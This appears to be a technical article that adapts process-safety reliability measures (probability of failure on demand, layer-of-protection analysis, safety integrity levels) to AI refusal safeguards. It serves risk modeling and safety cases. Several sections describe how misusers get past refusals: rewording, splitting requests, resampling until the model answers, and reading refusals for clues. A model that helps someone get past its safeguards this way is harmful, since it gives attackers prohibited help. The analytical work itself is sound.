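# Defining a Demand on an AI Refusal Safeguard When Misusers Can Retry

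## Probability of failure on demand and AI refusals

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective device fails when an event, called a demand, requires it to act. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants use it to rate equipment that stands idle most of the time, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 stays shut, on average, in one of every hundred pressure surges that should open it.

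AI developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This safeguard resembles the valve, and an analyst may want a PFD for it to include it alongside other barriers in a risk calculation. People rarely disagree about how many demands a valve has faced, but they can disagree about a model, because a person who is refused can ask again a few seconds later. The PFD depends heavily on whether that second request counts as a new demand.

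### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the simplest calculation that uses PFDs. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attendees at a 1997 conference of the Center for Chemical Process Safety agreed that there should be a book describing the method, and that book came out in 2001. The analyst takes one accident and one initiating event, meaning the first thing that goes wrong, and estimates how many times a year that event happens. Next comes a list of the protective layers that stand between the event and the accident, each with its PFD. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, writes the result as a product:

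accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* analyzes a distillation column as an example. A pressure control loop malfunctions and drives a valve towards its closed position, the pressure climbs, and the column may rupture and explode. The course puts the frequency of such malfunctions at one in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It gives no credit to the operator or to an interlock in the control system (one of its rules is that equipment from a failed control loop cannot count as protection against that loop's failure). It credits the relief valve with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. The explosion frequency is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.

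That is too often. The course's target for an accident that kills one person is 0.00001 a year, a hundred times lower, so the plant needs another layer. The designers propose an automatic function that shuts off heat to the column when the pressure gets too high. If it has a PFD of 0.01, the accident frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, which meets the target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes the same step in general terms, with the analyst working out how much risk reduction the target still requires and expressing it as a PFD for the new function.

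Engineers often quote the inverse of the PFD, the risk reduction factor (RRF). RRF = 1/PFD, so a PFD of 0.01 gives an RRF of 100. The functional safety standards sort both numbers into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), and for functions that act only on occasional demand the bands are these:

| Safety integrity level | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
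| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The heat shut-off in the example has an RRF of exactly 100, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. People are less reliable than most hardware. In *Control systems*, the British safety regulator HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. The same guidance uses PFD only for functions that act no more than once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that act more often. This distinction matters for a chatbot, as the next section explains.

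The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Under the international standard for the process industry, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), designers should look for shared causes of failure, such as a deposit that plugs both the relief valve and the pressure sensors. If two layers with a PFD of 0.01 each shared such a cause, their combined PFD would be much higher than the 0.0001 given by multiplication. Where analysts cannot rule out such links, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, a more involved method that can represent them.

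### What a refusal safeguard is and how it fails

Here, a refusal safeguard means a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, together with any filter that testers examine along with it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the training. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, including some in which it declines, for example, to explain how to build a bomb. They then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs preferred by human raters or by another AI system working from written principles. Filters are separate programs, often smaller language models, that read the user's query or the model's draft answer and can block it. The Forum calls such measures complementary layers of protection, which is close to the language of plant safety. Testers who measure the trained refusal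 and the filter as one safeguard don't have to claim that the two fail independently, which would be hard to defend if one cleverly worded query can get past both.

Queries of that sort are jailbreaks. An attacker, a person or group trying to get prohibited help from a model, words the query so that the training fails to produce a refusal. The attacker may rephrase the request, break it into steps or embed it in some other context. According to the Forum, jailbreaks work because current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a model that refuses to explain something still has the knowledge to explain it.

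Estimating a PFD requires a definition of failure. The process standard distinguishes dangerous failures, which can leave the safety system unable to act, from safe failures, or spurious trips, which shut the plant down when nothing was wrong. Only dangerous failures count toward the PFD. For a refusal safeguard, a dangerous failure is an answer that gives the help described in the threat model, the analyst's account of who might do harm and by what steps. A brusque refusal does not count, nor does an answer that touches on the forbidden subject but offers nothing the attacker could use.

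The estimated probability of failure on demand depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, twenty times each. A larger model labelled 83.1% of the responses as refusals, 5.9% as compliance and 10.9% as partial, meaning limited information with caveats. If only compliance counts as failure, the RRF is about 17. If partial answers count too, it drops to about 6. Neither figure suits a threat model about weapons, since the requests that drew the most compliance (45.9%) were for copyrighted material. An analyst also has to decide which partial answers would really help the attacker in question, because a general-purpose label doesn't distinguish them.

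A refusal of a harmless request is the counterpart of a spurious trip. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a model with no added defences refused 8 of 100 benign prompts, and 39 of the same 100 once a prompt primed it to refuse. Such refusals make the model less useful to users and limit how strict a developer can make a safeguard, but the PFD does not include them.

### Why the same request can get different answers

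A language model can refuse a request on Monday and answer the identical request on Tuesday without anyone having altered the model, whereas a relief valve in a given condition either opens at a given pressure or does not. The model's responses vary because it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If, for some request, 97% of the probability falls on tokens that begin a refusal and 3% on tokens that begin an answer, about three responses in a hundred will start out as answers. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token each time.

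Larsen measured this effect on refusals by giving the same 876 requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the draw) each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once over the twenty runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share that changed label between seeds at the same temperature rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Even 5.1% is more than one would expect at temperature zero, where the model always takes the top token. Larsen attributes those changes to tiny differences in the arithmetic of graphics processors and to inconsistency in the model that did the labelling.

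These models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and many of the changes were probably between refusal and a partial answer. Larsen also used requests without jailbreaks. The study is therefore good evidence that refusals vary by chance, but weak evidence of how much they vary in the much larger models that developers worry about most.

An attacker who has met a refusal can exploit the variation in two ways, which need different treatment in a calculation. Resampling is sending the same query again. Only the random draw changes, so every send has the same chance of success, and if each goes into a fresh conversation, the outcomes are independent. Retrying is sending a changed query, such as one with new wording, a different pretext or another language, which changes the chance of success. The attacker usually picks the new wording after seeing how the last one failed, so successive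 outcomes are not independent, and the attacker may be getting better. If the model will never answer a particular query, resampling it cannot succeed, but retrying may find a wording that works nearly every time.

A try is one query sent to obtain an answer that the safeguard should refuse. The single-try success probability, θ, is the chance that one try at a given harmful request gets a harmful answer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from traditional software to language models. It treats random generation and changes of wording as separate sources of variation, and warns that random generation and conversation history can each undermine the assumption that observations are independent.

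### One safeguard, two risk reduction factors

Take a safeguard that refuses 99 tries out of 100, so that θ = 0.01, and assume that the tries are independent. The chance that it refuses all of 100 tries is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is 0.366. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If each query is one demand, the PFD is 0.01 and the RRF is 100. If the demand is a campaign, meaning all of one attacker's tries at one harmful goal, and the attacker makes 100 tries, the same model has a PFD of 0.63 and an RRF of about 1.6. In a process plant, the first figures would describe a good relief valve, and the second a layer too weak to reach SIL 1.

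Either figure can be used correctly if it is multiplied by a frequency in the same unit, either queries or attackers. Suppose ten attackers a year each make 100 tries. Counting queries gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 harmful answers a year, and counting attackers gives 10 × 0.63, or about 6 successful attackers a year. The two results are consistent because some attackers succeed more than once. Multiplying ten attackers by the PFD for a query would wrongly give 0.1 successful attackers a year, which is about 60 times too low. This mistake is easy to make in LOPA because its initiating events are naturally things like "an attacker decides to try", while testing usually measures the refusal rate for single queries.

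The 63% figure also depends on every try having the same 1% chance of getting an answer. A 99% refusal rate over a set of requests could equally mean that the model always answers one request in a hundred and always refuses the other ninety-nine. Resampling would then not help the attacker, and the PFD for a campaign on a randomly chosen request would stay at 0.01 after 100 tries or 10,000. Larsen's results contain some of each pattern, since most requests kept one label through all twenty runs but a sizeable minority did not. A later section covers how to measure where a particular safeguard falls between these extremes.

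Zhao's formula for the PFD adds up the probabilities, in actual use, of all the demands on which the system fails dangerously. Zhao calls the pattern of demands in use the operational profile. For a relief valve, this profile depends on the physics of the process and the reliability of the pumps. For a refusal safeguard, attackers choose the demands and drop the ones that don't work. Zhao therefore separates reliability claims from security claims, which concern deliberate attack, and says that the first cannot replace the second. This is a fair objection to a PFD for refusals, but such a figure is still possible if it specifies which attackers it covers and how many tries they would make.

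The people who need the figure are mostly writing or checking two kinds of document. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with the older practice of safety engineering, describes risk assessment as a way of building that argument for people inside and outside the company. A reviewer who reads in a safety case that a safeguard "reduces risk a hundredfold" has to be able to ask what unit that risk is measured over.

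The other is the risk model, which traces the steps from a model's capabilities to real-world harm and estimates their likelihoods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that regulatory frameworks increasingly refer to such models, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but judges the practice immature compared with that of other safety-critical industries. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires an estimate of the probability that a specified type of attacker with access to a particular model succeeds at a given step of an attack. This probability is per attacker, so a per-query refusal rate can't be used to estimate it without an assumption about how many queries each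 attacker gets.

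## Deciding between a probability and a rate of failure

Engineers usually use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for safety functions that seldom act, and failures per hour for those that act more often. A popular chatbot may receive harmful requests every minute, which seems to call for an hourly rate. Whether it does depends on why engineers switch measures and whether a refusal safeguard fails the way a valve does.

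### Three modes of demand

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry. Both sort safety functions into modes by how often they are called on. The modes in the table come from *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), and the typical uses come from *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* (Lundteigen and Rausand).

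| Mode | When the function acts | Measure in IEC 61511 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | On demand, at most once a year | PFD | Emergency shutdown in a process plant |
| High demand | On demand, more than once a year | PFD or failures per hour | Safety functions built into machine controls |
| Continuous | All the time, as part of normal operation | Failures per hour | Railway signals and switches |

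An emergency shutdown may wait years for its first demand, and if a part breaks in the meantime, nobody notices until the pressure rises. Engineers therefore want to know the probability that the shutdown will be in a failed state when a demand arrives. A railway signal works all day, and a dangerous failure can lead straight to an accident, so engineers want to know how often it fails dangerously. The standards call this measure the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and the upper end of that range is about one failure in eleven years. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

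The scheme depends on counting demands, but IEC 61511 does not formally define the term. Lundteigen and colleagues interpret a demand as a predefined process state or event that requires the function to respond. In their example, a vessel collects waste gas on its way to a flare, and a demand occurs when the pressure reaches the set point that triggers the function. On that reading, if the pressure reaches the set point, falls back and returns ten minutes later, there have been two demands, even if one upset caused both. This ambiguity hardly matters when upsets come months apart, but it matters a great deal when an attacker rewords a refused request and sends it again.

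The mode can also change with the unit. If every harmful query is a demand, the refusal safeguard of almost any public model is well within high-demand mode. But if a demand is one attacker's whole campaign, and the threat model concerns a rare kind of weapon, there might be less than one demand a year, which is low-demand mode. An analyst therefore can't use the mode to choose the unit.

### What happens to the calculation when demands come often

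King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows why engineers don't use the PFD everywhere, with an example of a safety function that fails dangerously 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. Staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the average PFD is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years.

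If 100 demands a year reach the same function, the same multiplication gives 100 × 0.02 = 2 accidents a year. King points out that this is impossible, because an accident cannot happen more often than the function fails, and this function fails once in 25 years.

The error comes from the half-year. With 100 demands a year, the next demand arrives within about four days of the fault, and the resulting accident shows everyone that the function has failed. It never spends half a year broken and unnoticed, so 0.02 greatly overstates the chance that a given demand finds it broken. King corrects for this with a formula for a simple function without redundant parts:

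H = λ(1 − exp(−DT/2))

H is the accident frequency, λ the rate of dangerous failures, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. When DT is small, exp(−DT/2) is close to 1 − DT/2, and the formula reduces to H ≈ D × λT/2, which is the ordinary product of demand rate and PFD. When DT is large, the exponential term vanishes and H = λ. However many demands arrive, there are no more accidents than failures. King's failure rate and test interval give these results:

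| Demands a year | Accidents a year, by simple product | Accidents a year, by King's formula | Demands per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00195 | 51 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0157 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0397 | 252 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 | 2,500 |

The last column is a risk reduction factor (RRF), which Lundteigen and Rausand describe as the factor by which a function cuts the frequency of demands that get through to the next layer. It rises from 51 to 2,500 although the equipment and test schedule are the same in every row, and accidents become about twenty times more frequent. A high RRF in high-demand mode may therefore reflect little more than a large number of demands. The same could happen with a model if attackers send many queries that had no chance of working.

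King also describes a real oil and gas project in which the difference affected what the company had to buy. The function protected a flare drum from overpressure. The project team expected demands to be rare, but the operations staff, who had run similar plants for years, estimated about 22 a year. Two mechanical devices, a bursting disc and a rupture pin valve, backed up the function. The calculation multiplied three probabilities (0.01, 0.01 and 0.2) for what had to go wrong after the function failed, and the target was one explosion in a million years.

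The high-demand method sets the function's failure rate times 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 equal to 10⁻⁶ a year. The function may then fail 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. The low-demand method also multiplies by the 22 demands, which gives a required PFD of 0.0023, or SIL 2. King concludes that SIL 1 was enough and that a SIL 2 function would have added unnecessary design, installation and maintenance costs. Such cases make up at most about 10% of the functions in the process-industry projects that King surveyed, and engineers often fail to recognize them.

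Lundteigen and colleagues find the same effect in their own flare example. For a fixed accident target, the required probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls from 0.005 at two demands a year to 0.0005 at twenty, which moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The required hourly failure rate stays the same. Meeting the PFD through testing also becomes impractical. At twenty demands a year the function would need about 36 tests a year, or about 359 if the accident target were ten times stricter. Testing nearly once a day would wear out the equipment. The whitepaper recommends that engineers count successful responses to real demands as tests, and calls for industry guidance on how to do it.

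IEC 61511 gives no guidance on choosing between PFD and PFH in high-demand mode, and specialists disagree about where the boundary should lie. Lundteigen and Rausand ask why it should be one demand a year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a PFD that depends on the demand rate, assuming that each demand also works as a test. Hokstad would use this PFD, or the rate at which demands meet a failed system, for both low and high demand, and keep PFH mainly for continuous operation. The criterion in the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 was closer to the reason for the distinction. It classed a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as tests, because tests were then unlikely to find a fault before a demand did.

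King's ceiling and Hokstad's PFD both assume that a demand reveals a hidden fault, so that staff can repair it. A model that answers one harmful query in a hundred by chance has no such fault. After answering one, it is exactly as likely as before to refuse the next. Ten times as many tries therefore produce ten times as many harmful answers on average, with no ceiling. For chance answers, multiplying the number of tries by the failure probability is correct at any demand rate, including rates at which it gives nonsense for a valve.

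### Unavailability and wrong answers

The valve and the model also differ in a way that affects what PFD means. IEC 61508 defines the PFD as the unavailability of the safety system when a demand occurs. Unavailability is the probability that the system is unable to do its job at a given instant. For equipment that staff test periodically, it follows a sawtooth curve. It is low just after a test, rises as hidden faults have more time to appear, and drops again after the next test. The SIL bands for low demand use the average of this curve, PFDavg. King's figure of 0.02 is such an average, since the unavailability of that function climbs from zero to about 0.04 over the year.

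In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, Ladkin argues that PFDavg is not the same quantity as the probability that software responds wrongly to a demand. Suppose that software responds wrongly to each demand with the same probability, independently of the others. This is a Bernoulli process, and Ladkin writes its failure probability as pfd, in lower case. After a wrong response, the software restarts. If demands never come closer together than the restart time, the software is always available when one arrives, so its unavailability and its PFDavg are both zero, even if it responds wrongly to one demand in ten. Ladkin concludes that pfd and PFDavg "cannot strictly be compared".

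The argument also applies to refusals. A model that refuses 99 harmful queries and answers the hundredth was in service for all hundred, so its PFDavg would be zero by the definition Ladkin uses, which is useless as a safety rating. Testers who count refusals are measuring Ladkin's pfd.

An analyst can multiply the safeguard's probability of failure by the frequency of attacks, since layer of protection analysis does not depend on why a layer fails. But the low-demand SIL bands refer to PFDavg, and a SIL also carries requirements that have no obvious meaning for a single model. For example, Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode to keep working with one hardware fault present. An analyst may therefore say that a refusal safeguard has an RRF of 100 for a stated unit, but shouldn't call it a SIL 2 safeguard.

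A note to the standard's definition, which the chapter quotes, weakens Ladkin's conclusion. According to the note, the PFD includes contributions from both hidden faults that have developed since the last test and failures that the demands themselves cause, which have a fixed probability per demand. If per-demand failures belong in the PFD, the PFDavg of software with a constant chance of failure would be roughly Ladkin's pfd, not zero. The note is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers only unavailability, and engineers could reasonably read the standard either way. For an AI safety case, it is enough to state which quantity the tests measured.

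Under IEC 61508, every software failure is systematic, so a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. Ladkin accepts this and attributes the randomness to the inputs, since nobody knows which ones will arrive. The premise that failures repeat needs adjusting for language models, because identical requests got different answers in Larsen's repeated runs. An analyst can keep the premise by treating the random seed as part of the input.

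### Lucky tries and standing jailbreaks

The standard's two kinds of failure correspond fairly well to the two ways an attacker can get past a refusal. For a simple function they add up to approximately

PFD ≈ γ + λT/2

where γ is the probability that a demand itself causes a failure, and λT/2 is the contribution of hidden faults, as in King's example.

A lucky try, meaning an answer that an attacker gets by resampling, belongs to γ. The number of lucky tries depends on how many tries attackers make, not on how long the model has been in use. The standard notes that tests cannot detect failures of this kind, which is true here in the sense that passing a test with a query gives no assurance that the model will refuse it the next time it is sent. Testers can still estimate γ by sending a query many times and counting the answers, but they can't find a broken part and replace it, as a maintenance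 crew could.

A standing jailbreak resembles a hidden fault. Once an attacker finds a pretext that gets an answer nearly every time, the safeguard is in a failed state for that attacker until the developer retrains the model or adds a filter that recognizes the pretext. Duration matters here, unlike for lucky tries, because a jailbreak that works for a year gives the attacker more opportunities than one that works for a week. The nearest equivalent of a proof test is red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguard on the developer's behalf. Monitoring real conversations can serve the same purpose.

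The comparison fails in ways that affect the numbers. A valve sticks because it has corroded or fouled, and physical conditions in the plant determine when that happens. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that was probably there when the developer released the model, and how soon somebody discovers it depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are. An engineer can estimate a valve's failure rate from experience with similar valves, but the discovery rate for jailbreaks on a new model could jump in the week after someone publishes a better search method.

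A stuck valve fails on every demand, while a jailbreak defeats the safeguard only for people who know it. Two attackers who send queries in the same minute can therefore have very different chances of getting past the safeguard. An average over all attackers hides this difference and changes whenever the jailbreak spreads.

The most serious difference is in detection. After an explosion, the plant's staff know that the function has failed. A successful jailbreak looks to its user like an ordinary helpful response, and the user has every reason not to report it. Unless the developer notices, nobody repairs the fault after its first use, and King's ceiling of one accident per failure no longer applies. The estimate of 2 accidents a year, which was absurd for the valve, would be quite possible for a jailbreak that stays open for months while many attackers use it. For the same reason, a developer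 can't count each refusal as a successful test, the way Lundteigen and colleagues propose for valves. A refusal of one query is only weak evidence about the wording that another attacker has found.

Many real jailbreaks probably lie between these two cases. Rewording a query might raise the chance of an answer from 1% to 20%. The attacker has then put the safeguard into a state where γ is much higher, and can resample until it answers. Tests that send each query only once can miss this combination of rewording and resampling, because most of the responses will be refusals.

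How the two kinds of failure behave over time also determines when to use a rate. The hourly failure rate of a valve under frequent demand is a property of the equipment, but for lucky tries the rate depends mostly on traffic. At 1,000 tries a year, a safeguard that fails on 1% of them has an hourly failure rate of about 0.0011, more than a hundred times too high for SIL 1. If attackers make only 100 tries a year, the rate drops by a factor of ten although the model is the same. Ladkin makes a related point about software in general, that converting a per-demand failure probability into a rate over time requires knowing how demands arrive, which is a separate random process.

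For harmful answers that occur by chance, a probability per demand is the right measure of the safeguard, provided the analyst defines the demand. The yearly number of harmful answers is still useful for estimating a deployed model's total risk, but it depends on the attackers as well as the model. Standing jailbreaks require two other measures, the rate at which attackers find new ones and the time each stays open. Both can matter more than the refusal rate, which includes neither.

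### Limits per attempt and per minute

Computer security has long dealt with repeated attempts, because anyone who guesses a wrong password can guess again. The American standard FIPS 140-2 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. It requires that a single random attempt to authenticate have less than a one in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding, and that the chance of any success among several attempts within one minute be less than one in 100,000.

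The second limit restricts how fast an attacker can guess. A mechanism that barely meets the limit for one attempt can allow only about ten attempts a minute, while a random eight-digit PIN, with a one in 100 million chance per guess, can allow almost a thousand. A designer who wants to allow more attempts has to make each one less likely to succeed. A developer could write a refusal requirement in the same form, with one limit for a single query and another for everything one account sends in a day.

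However, the window has to match how long an attacker will keep trying. If each minute of guessing has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the maximum the standard allows, someone who guesses without a break has a 1.4% chance of getting in after a day and more than 99% after a year. Lockouts and longer passwords make such an attack unrealistic in most systems, but the per-minute limit doesn't rule it out. If a misuser of an AI model would work on a goal for three months, a daily limit is little help in predicting whether they will succeed.

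NIST, the US agency that issues these standards, replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019. The newer standard refers to an international document for its module requirements instead of listing them. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move to its historical list on 21 September 2026. The older limits are useful here only as an example of how to state one safeguard's strength in two units.

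Biometrics, the recognition of people by features such as fingerprints or faces, provides a similar precedent. The ISO/IEC (2021) standard for testing biometric systems lists the false match rate under the performance of one-to-one comparisons and the false accept rate under the performance of a verification system. It thus separates an error in comparing two samples from an error in accepting a person, and a tester has to report which one a number refers to. The owner of a locked building cares whether a stranger got in, so the false accept rate is the one that matters to them. In a misuse risk model, a false accept corresponds to an attacker getting the help, and an individual query corresponds more closely to a comparison.

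This precedent is of limited use for AI misuse because the ISO/IEC standard does not cover measuring error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A false accept rate measured under it describes strangers whose features happen to resemble an enrolled person's, not someone using a forged fingerprint. Refusal rates on a fixed list of harmful requests have the same limit, since an attacker can write better requests.

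FIPS 140-2 comes closer to the problem of an attacker who learns. Its limits assume random guessing, and to protect that assumption, it also requires that feedback during a login attempt not weaken the mechanism. For example, a login screen shouldn't reveal that the first four characters of a password were correct. If it did, each wrong guess would improve the next, and multiplying the number of attempts by the chance per attempt would understate the risk. A chatbot can hardly follow this rule because it has to respond in some way. A refusal that names the offending part of a request shows the attacker what to change, and even a bare refusal reveals something when a slightly different wording gets an answer.

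## Counting each query or each conversation as a demand

The smallest unit an analyst can choose is the query. Each harmful query is then one demand, and each harmful answer is one failure. The estimate needs only two counts:

PFD per query = harmful answers / harmful queries

Developers usually publish the share of harmful queries that the model handled safely, so a reader has to subtract that share from one to get the PFD.

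### Why testers use single queries

Single queries are easy to test because a tester only has to send a prompt and have a person or another model grade the response, without simulating a user who writes back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, compares that model with earlier Claude models by harmless response rate, the share of prompts to which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The RRF columns below show one divided by the remaining share.

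| Model | Harmless responses, API | RRF per query, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | RRF per query, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 19 | 99.53% | 213 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 27 | 98.54% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 30 | 99.20% | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 33 | 99.54% | 217 |

Anthropic tested the API, which other companies use to connect their software to the model, without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The chat application claude.ai has a system prompt that includes safety instructions. These instructions raise Fable 5.1's RRF about elevenfold and change the ranking, since Fable 5.1 has the lowest RRF on the API and Opus 5 has the lowest on claude.ai. An attacker who can use either would choose the API, so anyone who uses the claude.ai figure in a risk analysis has to explain why attackers can't use the API. Both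 sets of figures leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, such as automated checks during a conversation.

Because every model gets the same list, a tester can rerun it after each change to a model, or an outsider can repeat the comparison. Independent organizations also publish comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The score can help someone choose a model, but an analyst can't convert it into a PFD, because two models with the same score may fail to refuse very different shares of harmful requests.

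Counting each query as a demand also fits the way engineers test software. In the simple case that Zhao describes, testers draw demands at random from the operational profile, return the system to the same state after each one, and judge every outcome with a procedure that reliably detects failure. The outcomes then behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the share of failures estimates the PFD and a standard formula gives the margin of error. Starting a new chat for each prompt resets the system, but drawing prompts from actual use is much harder, and most refusal tests don't attempt it.

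Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in use. Refusal tests mostly resemble debug testing. Anthropic, for example, grades responses to its harmful prompts conservatively to see a larger variety of failures. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. The graders counted that kind of detail as a failure, even in many responses that discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1's PFD of 0.053 on the API therefore probably overstates how often the model gives an attacker real help with these prompts.

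Rare faults also matter more when a system has attackers. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these would reduce the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would reduce it by 0.2. For ordinary users, it makes sense to fix the common faults first. But an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, and can use a rare one every day after finding it. A test that samples queries at random could send thousands without including the one wording that causes a failure.

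### How a refusal produces the next demand

Layer of protection analysis treats the initiating frequency as independent of the layer. A relief valve that works does not cause the next pressure surge, but a refusal often prompts another query because the user still wants an answer. The number of demands therefore depends on how well the safeguard works.

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attacker sends one query and stops as soon as the model gives a harmful answer. After each refusal, the attacker tries again with probability r. Each query leads to another with probability r(1 − θ), the chance that the model refuses and the attacker persists, where θ is the chance of an answer on a single try. Adding up the resulting series gives

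queries per attacker = 1 / (1 − r(1 − θ))

and, since each query has a chance θ of being the one that succeeds,

chance that the attacker succeeds = θ / (1 − r(1 − θ)).

| Chance of trying again after a refusal (r) | Chance of an answer per query (θ) | Queries per attacker | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 50% |

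Suppose a hundred attackers have r = 0.9, and a developer makes the safeguard ten times better per query, from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.01. Before the change, the logs contain about 526 harmful queries. An analyst who multiplies that number by the new PFD predicts 5 successful attackers. The true number is 9, because the attackers now send about 917 queries. If the attackers are more persistent, with r = 0.99, the same calculation predicts 9 successes when there are 50.

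Real attackers are less regular than this. They get bored or run out of money, and they may learn from a refusal what to change, so θ can change from one query to the next. Each of these effects breaks the assumption that queries arrive independently of the safeguard, but they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. If a refusal discourages the attacker, for example, the old traffic figure is too high.

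Persistence also distorts averages taken from logs of real use. If one attacker gets a harmful answer on the first query and another gives up after 99 refusals, the model has failed once in 100 demands, counted per query. That is an RRF of 100, even though half of the attackers succeeded. If the second attacker had stopped after nine refusals, the RRF per query would have been 10, with the same model and the same harm. The RRF of King's valve rose in a similar way, because demands became more frequent.

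A hundred such queries also give less information than 100 separate trials. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, so treating them as independent makes the margin of error look too narrow. If 2,000 harmful queries in a log came from 20 people, the analyst has closer to 20 observations. Zhao recommends keeping conversation boundaries, conversation order and group identifiers in the data, subject to privacy limits. Without those records, an analyst can't tell how many people the queries came from.

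A test with a fixed list of prompts avoids these problems because the tester sends the next prompt regardless of how the model responded to the last one. But the test leaves out the attacker's main advantage, the ability to respond to a refusal.

### How the choice of queries affects the average

The PFD per query is an average that changes with the mix of queries, even if the model stays the same. In Zhao's example from ordinary question answering, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who needs both kinds of task equally often would get correct answers 73% of the time, and one who needs the easier kind nine times out of ten would get them 87% of the time.

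Refusal rates vary at least as much between subjects. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of harmful prompts across all 16 policy areas on the API, but on only 0.10% of those about child safety and 0.70% of those about suicide and self-harm. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from prompts about illegal drugs. An analyst assessing biological weapons can't use the overall figure, because it mainly depends on how many drug prompts the testers wrote and how strictly they graded them. The analyst needs a failure rate from queries relevant to their threat model, even if there are far fewer of them.

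Software testers can test failure-prone cases more often than these occur in use, then weight each result to correct for the unrepresentative sample. Zhao calls for this when one test has to both find faults and estimate their frequency. The weights require an estimate of how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Past records can provide that estimate for a customer-service chatbot, but records of past attacks cover only the attackers the developer noticed, using methods that worked or failed on an older model.

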